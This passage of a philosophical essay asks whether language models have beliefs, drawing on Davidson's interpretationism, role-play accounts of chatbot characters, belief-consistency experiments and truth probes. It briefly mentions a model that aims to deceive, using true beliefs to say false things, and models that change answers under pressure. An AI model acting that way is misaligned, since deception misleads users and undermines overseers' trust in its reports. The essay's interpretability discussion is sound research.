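Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, reply that two running copies of the same model are more alike than two doctors. If the second doctor had exactly the memories and dispositions of the first, it would be much less odd to say that the first doctor's mental life had continued. They admit that this reply doesn't cover cases where a company sends easy questions to a small model and hard ones to a large one. Their fuller answer is that a chatbot's mind, if it has one, arises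 in the conversation, as the user and the model each work out what to expect from the other, whereas Birch assumes that it must be inside the model.

### Playing Columbus

Keeling and Street are interested in characters, the person-like things that models simulate. The idea goes back to Murray Shanahan and colleagues, who proposed in 2023 that we describe what chatbots do as role play. Their example was the game of twenty questions. A person playing it thinks of an object and answers with that object in mind, but a chatbot that produced only its answers had nowhere to store its choice. If you asked it to reveal the object, then went back a step and asked again, it might name a different one that also fitted all its earlier answers.

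There was no fact about which object such a chatbot had in mind, and an ideal interpreter would not have attributed to it a belief about that. This is less true of current models that write out their reasoning before they answer. A model can name a teapot in its reasoning before the first question, and it has then settled on a teapot for as long as that note stays in the text it is working from.

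Keeling and Street argue that characters can have beliefs, desires and intentions. They rely on Dennett's view that a pattern is real if it lets us describe something more briefly than a complete record of the details would. In the Game of Life, a computer simulation, squares on a grid switch on and off according to fixed rules, and some groups of squares seem to glide across the grid. These "gliders" are real patterns because we can predict where one will be without working out every square. Keeling and Street think a character's beliefs are real in the same way, since nobody could predict a conversation from the user's neurons and the model's parameters. They leave open whether interpretationism is true and claim only that characters plausibly have minds if it is.

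Keeling and Street don't want to attribute minds to everything that people treat as a companion. In the film *Cast Away*, a man stranded on an island talks to a volleyball, but we can predict what the ball will do without attributing thoughts to it. A harder case is a game of Dungeons and Dragons in which Roberta plays the Ruthless Queen and Callum plays Cadenza the Bard. The Queen snaps at Cadenza whenever he speaks out of turn, and we can predict this by attributing contempt to her. Keeling and Street still deny that the Queen has a mind, because Roberta's and Callum's minds explain the game more simply and reliably than those two plus minds for their characters.

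The same might be said about chatbots. Suppose a history teacher asks one to play Christopher Columbus for her class, and it tells the children that it has reached the Indies. A girl asks it to drop the act for a moment and say where Columbus really landed. It answers that he landed in the Bahamas, then goes back to talking about the Indies. Columbus's beliefs don't explain the remark about the Bahamas. We can explain everything the chatbot said if we attribute to whatever is playing Columbus both knowledge of the Bahamas and the aim of giving the class a convincing performance. By the reasoning that Keeling and Street apply to the Ruthless Queen, the beliefs belong to the player rather than to Columbus.

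They reject the view that the model has a mind of its own and is playing a character that has none. Their position is easier to defend for the assistant that most users talk to, since it seldom steps out of its role and its replies give us no reason to distinguish the player from the character. The player also doesn't have to be the parameters alone. In the classroom example, it could be Chalmers's thread, which includes the teacher's request.

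Congdon thinks that role play makes quasi-beliefs much less useful. If he tells a model to act as a villain, its quasi-beliefs "invert instantly", and if he tells it to act as a Python interpreter and output only code, there is hardly anyone left to talk to. He infers that we are describing a prediction about one context, not a psychological state. But we don't say that an actor's beliefs invert when he plays a villain, as long as he can tell us afterwards what he really thinks. It would be harder to attribute beliefs to a model if it had no views to report after the role play, or reported different ones each time.

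A model is more likely to lack consistent preferences than consistent beliefs about facts. Congdon finds that the Claude models support animal welfare across many contexts, but that such lasting preferences are rather rare. An actor who plays a villain still has his own wants after the play, but a model that has played one may have few to return to beyond those its developers trained into the assistant.

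### Sixteen questions about one patient

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* cites several earlier studies in which models made contradictory decisions when researchers reframed a problem, acted against their stated beliefs, or gave probabilities that broke the rules of probability. Its own experiment tests whether a single degree of belief could still explain a model's varied answers.

The researchers gave each model 500 cases in each of three settings. In the first, the model judged whether a patient needed a test for chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read the record of a game of Werewolf and judged whether a given player was secretly the werewolf. In the third, it predicted which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average result. The researchers asked about each case in 16 ways. Some requests were for a probability, as a number or on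 a scale, and others were for a decision, sometimes with instructions on how to decide.

Suppose a model gives a 60 per cent probability that a patient has the disease. It should order a test if researchers tell it to do so whenever the probability is above one in three, or if they tell it that missing a sick patient is twice as bad as testing a healthy one. It should also accept a bet that wins two dollars if the patient is sick and loses one dollar if she is not. The threshold in all three cases is a probability of one in three, so a model that responded this way in only one of them would be hard to interpret.

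To test for this, the researchers assumed that one number, *z*, lies behind all of a model's answers about a case. It runs from 0 to 1, and they interpret it as the model's degree of belief. For yes-or-no decisions they assumed that

logit Pr(yes) = *α* + *β* · logit(*z*),

where logit(*p*) is the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). The numbers *α* and *β* belong to the request, and *z* belongs to the case. Together, *α* and *β* fix a threshold at which the model is as likely to say yes as no, and *β* determines how sharply it switches there. For example, let the threshold be one third. If *β* is 4, the model will say yes about 94 per cent of the time when *z* is 0.5 and about 6 per cent of the time when *z* is 0.2. If *β* is 1, the figures are 67 and 33 per cent, so *z* is a much poorer guide to what it will do.

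The researchers estimated *z* from a model's stated probabilities to predict its decisions, then estimated *z* from its decisions to predict its stated probabilities. For the most capable models, the predictions put pairs of cases in the right order 80 to 95 per cent of the time and accounted for 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in the answers. Adding a second hidden number, or replacing the formula with a more flexible one, made no detectable difference. The predictions remained good for a setting or a framing of the decision that the researchers had not used to fit the formula. Weaker models were much less predictable. They said yes more often as *z* rose, but the relationship was loose, and some seemed to use a different numerical scale for each framing.

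When the researchers asked models for percentages, the answers were relatively good measures of *z*, especially for the strongest models. This counts against the objection that a stated percentage is only more generated text. The researchers also let a model reason for a while, copied it several times at that point, and questioned each copy separately. They found that a model's beliefs change meaningfully as it reasons, so it is sometimes useful to distinguish the beliefs of one running copy from those of the underlying model. This result fits Chalmers's threads better than it fits the view that the parameters are the believer.

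An interpretationist should take this study seriously, because the researchers predicted new behaviour from an attributed belief. But a hospital's printed formula for estimating the risk of kidney disease would do even better, since a nurse could compare its output with any threshold and her decisions would be perfectly consistent. Unlike the formula, the models did this in three unrelated settings and followed instructions in ordinary English. The study looked at only one uncertain claim at a time, so the 16 requests don't test holism, which concerns how a belief about this patient's kidneys fits with beliefs about kidneys in general, blood tests and what illness is. The study also shows little about what the models want, since the researchers told them what to aim for in many of the requests.

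### How much inconsistency is too much?

Davidson thought that an interpreter could accept only limited inconsistency. Someone who believes that Tahiti is east of Honolulu should believe that Honolulu is west of Tahiti. If we are sure that she believes this, and she then says something we take to mean that Tahiti is west of Honolulu, we have probably misunderstood her. Davidson based this on holism, not on how seldom people contradict themselves. A belief with different logical relations to the others would be a different belief. He wrote that "what is too far out of line is not thought", meaning that a thinker can't break simple logical rules widely or often and still have thoughts.

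He gave no figure, and people are inconsistent enough to make one hard to choose. In an experiment that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1974, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number and then estimated what percentage of the countries in the United Nations were African. The median estimate was 25 among people who saw the wheel stop at 10, and 45 among those who saw it stop at 65. Nobody concluded that these people had no beliefs about Africa. They presumably had vague beliefs that they had to turn into a number on the spot.

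In his essays on irrationality, according to Cavell, Davidson distinguished between believing a contradiction and believing each of two contradictory things separately. A man may believe that his drinking is under control and also believe, on the evidence, that it isn't. To make sense of such cases, Davidson divided the mind into partly independent groups of beliefs and desires, each reasonably consistent. An interpreter can then attribute both beliefs to the man if something keeps them apart.

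One could think of a model as divided in this way, with a separate group of beliefs for each conversation or character. But the divisions in Davidson's man are exceptions within a mostly coherent mind, and he is one man partly because most of his beliefs are on both sides of the division. The Columbus of the classroom and the cook's assistant also agree on a great deal, such as what ships are and that people eat. Their differences are fairly easy to explain by what the teacher and the cook asked for, so this kind of inconsistency doesn't make it much harder to interpret the model charitably.

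Charity is harder to apply when a model's answer changes for a reason irrelevant to the question. The word "really" made one of the models that Suzgun and colleagues tested far worse at reporting what a user believed. But people were swayed by an equally irrelevant number on the wheel of fortune, so this alone can't disqualify the model. Davidson's remark about simple logical relations suggests considering how obvious the conflict is and how often it occurs. Few people can see at once that someone who gives a 60 per cent probability ought to accept a bet at two to one, but anybody can see that a guest who can't eat nuts shouldn't have satay sauce. If the chatbot often recommended satay sauce later in the same conversation, an interpreter wouldn't be persuaded that it believed what the cook had said about her guest, however accurate it was about kidney patients.

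### The sheep and the goats

If behaviour leaves it unclear what a model believes, researchers can inspect every parameter and every intermediate result, which nobody can do with a brain. Davidson argued in "Representation and Interpretation" that this kind of knowledge would not tell us what a machine thinks. Even someone who built an exact copy of a person could know all its physics, biology and neurology and have no idea what it was thinking.

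He explained how this is possible by imagining himself counting sheep as he falls asleep, with an occasional goat among them. He is too drowsy to remember the words "sheep" and "goat", but he can still number the animals. Of the first twelve, numbers 3, 9, 10 and 11 are goats and the rest are sheep. So he can pick out each animal by its number, and can even list all the goats so far. But his numbers don't let him frame the hypothesis that goats have horns, or any other that goes beyond the animals he has already seen. In the same way, each thought in a machine might be identical with some physical state that an engineer could describe exactly, even if the engineer's vocabulary had no term that covered all and only the beliefs that it is raining.

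The story shows only that this could be so. Davidson then argued that it is. A program specifies symbols and the rules for changing them, but not what the symbols refer to or when they are true. By Davidson's externalism, Columbus could have been wrong that the world was round, but he couldn't have believed it if there had been no world. Davidson put most weight on rationality. To find out what someone thinks, an interpreter has to find her largely rational by the interpreter's own standards, whereas a physicist doesn't have to find quarks rational. He thought that no description of the machinery, however complete, could replace that judgment.

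Davidson expected that a better understanding of the brain would explain more and more precisely why people think and act as they do, but he denied that it could ever replace interpretation.

Language model researchers have since recorded a model's inner activity as it processes many true and false sentences, and trained a probe to tell the two groups apart. They then try the probe on new sentences. The drowsy man in the story can't do this. It is as though he had weighed each animal and found that every goat weighed less than 60 kilos and every sheep weighed more. If animal 13 weighed 50 kilos, he could then guess that it was a goat. The story doesn't settle whether beliefs have any such physical mark, and researchers have to find that out by experiment.

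But someone who could already recognize a goat had to sort the first twelve animals. If an unusually fat goat came along, we would give up the rule about weight, not the claim that it was a goat. Davidson could say that we likewise judge a probe's results by our interpretation of the model, so the probe can extend that interpretation to new cases but can't show that it is entirely wrong.

### Looking for attitudes

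In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) argues that researchers should look inside models for propositional attitudes as well as concepts. Finding that the concepts *kill* and *humans* are active in a model doesn't tell us whether it is representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". We also need to know the model's attitude to what it represents, because a model that believes a war has broken out is very different from one that has a war as its goal. Thought logging, his proposal for recording a system's attitudes over time, would therefore have to record whether the system believes, wants or merely supposes each proposition.

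Chalmers distinguishes active attitudes from those that are only available. Someone who is asleep believes that Paris is the capital of France, though she isn't thinking about it. In a model, he suggests, the lasting beliefs would be in the parameters and the active ones in the activity that passes through them. This complicates the choice between candidates, because the cook's thread and the class's thread could share a belief about Paris, stored in their common parameters, although only the cook's thread believes anything about her guest.

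Chalmers avoids some of the dispute about minds by broadening the idea of an attitude. In this broader sense, a thermostat can represent the temperature as 60 degrees and have 70 degrees as its goal without our having to say that it thinks. Davidson could accept this, since he said much the same about the computer with the flight timetable.

### Four standards for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four standards that an inner representation should meet before we call it belief-like. A representation can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree, and a pattern that correlates with true sentences is not enough to count as a belief.

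They looked inside models because the usual ways of finding out what someone believes didn't work on models. We can offer a person a dollar if it rains or a dollar if it snows and see which she chooses, but a model can't receive the dollar and may not care about it. They doubted that behaviour alone would reveal stable beliefs. That doubt was reasonable in 2024, but *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* has since found a fairly stable pattern in the behaviour of strong models, partly by using bets with no real payout.

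**Accuracy.** On subjects where we would expect the model to know the answer, most of what the representation marks as true should be true. True beliefs are supposed to help explain why the model does so well, and they couldn't if it had hardly any. This condition is close to the part of charity that Davidson called correspondence. As with Karla and the rain, the interpreter has to begin with easy cases, such as whether Paris is in France, rather than whether Keynesian economics is broadly correct.

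A probe's high accuracy doesn't show that it detects truth, because true sentences in any list of settled facts also share other properties, such as being easy to check online or being believed by most Westerners. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes that identified true sentences very well, but the sentences they used contained no negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, so the probes had not been detecting truth in general.

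**Coherence.** The representation should treat logically related sentences consistently. A model that marks "Paris is in France" as true should mark "Paris is not in France" as false, and it should treat "The cup is to the right of the dog" the same way as "The dog is to the left of the cup". This consistency should extend to combinations, such as "Paris is in France and Proust was French". Researchers can test for coherence without knowing the answers. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but the representation should reflect that it is either even or odd.

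Collin Burns and colleagues used a version of this standard to search for a model's beliefs without labels. Herrmann and Levinstein found the method fragile and point out that many things besides beliefs are coherent. For example, the claims in a consistent work of fiction fit together logically, but nobody has to believe them.

**Uniformity** requires that the same representation track truth across subjects, so that a probe trained on cities also works on numbers or plants. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that this standard is partly for our convenience. A model might track truth differently for each subject. It would then have beliefs in some sense, but we would have no general way to read them. They report some weak evidence against uniformity. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that the direction in a model's activity that separated true from false could differ even between positive and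 negative sentences about cities.

**Use.** The model should rely on the representation in deciding what to output. Researchers can test this by altering the model's internal activity, as they did with the Othello board. Suppose a model recommends an umbrella for a rainy walk. If researchers push its representation of "Umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity and it starts to recommend a newspaper, that is evidence of use. Marks and Tegmark ran such tests by asking models whether a statement was true and altering what seemed to be their representation of its truth. But Herrmann and Levinstein point out that a belief's effects depend on other factors too. A model that aims to deceive, for example, also does better with true beliefs, but it will use them to say false things.

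They leave open whether a model's beliefs should also be stable over time. We expect this of people, whose beliefs mostly stay the same from one day to the next. Davidson's interpretation of Karla also depended on stability, since he assumed that "Es regnet" meant the same on Tuesday as on Friday.

### Belief or mere acceptance?

Later work has addressed some of these problems. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, describe findings that sufficiently large models have a clear direction for truth, which carries over between sets of sentences. Changing this direction changes which statements a model treats as true. Other researchers have found two directions, one that generalises to new topics and one that depends on whether a sentence is positive or negative. Friedman and Duede conclude that there is no consensus on whether models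 have beliefs.

They also worry that researchers find what they look for. With the model trained on Othello, researchers got very different results when they labelled each occupied square by whether the piece belonged to the player about to move, instead of as black or white. A researcher looking for a representation of truth may get a good result even if the model is tracking what experts widely believe.

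Their main objection is that probes can't separate belief from acceptance. The philosopher Michael Bratman used "acceptance" for treating something as settled for practical purposes, whether or not you believe it. A barrister accepts that her client is innocent while she is defending him. In court, this looks a lot like belief, because it guides what she says, fits with her other statements, and is something she relies on whatever she is asked. To find out whether she believes it, we would have to see what she says at home, or whether she would lend him her car. Beliefs tend to stay the same across contexts and change with the evidence, while acceptance changes with what is at stake.

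A probe that meets all four standards could still be detecting acceptance rather than belief, which matters for models that give way under pressure. When de Haan and colleagues asked Claude "Why?" and it changed its answer about Jake's shoe box, it may have accepted a different answer for the sake of the conversation. Even if a probe showed its representation of the old answer moving towards falsity, we wouldn't know whether its belief had changed.

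Friedman and Duede use an example from neuroscience to argue that researchers should study behaviour before mechanisms. Some fish sense their surroundings with weak electric fields. Researchers had mapped in detail how these fish respond to signals that cover the whole body. They realised only after watching the fish catch prey that these signals were mostly communication and that prey produces narrower ones. They then discovered a mechanism for processing the narrow signals. For language models, Friedman and Duede recommend varying the training, the prompts, the available tools and the length of conversation that the model can draw on, and seeing what it does. They think researchers can do much of this without deciding whether models have mental states.

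This view agrees with Davidson's about where the evidence for beliefs comes from, but it doesn't rest on his argument about rationality. It also leaves a role for evidence from inside the model. Experiments that alter a model's internal activity show that some representations affect its answers, and they show this more directly than observing its behavior could. They don't yet show that a model has a single representation of truth, that the representation concerns truth rather than common opinion, or that the model believes what it marks as true.

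Suppose researchers run their best probe on the history teacher's chatbot while it plays Columbus. If the chatbot writes that it has reached the Indies and the probe classifies the statement as false, that would be a good reason to attribute beliefs to the player rather than to Columbus. But the researchers probably trained the probe on plain statements of fact, and it might fail on a performance, just as Azaria and Mitchell's probes failed on negated statements. To check, the researchers would have to interrupt the game and ask where Columbus really landed, as the girl in the class did.
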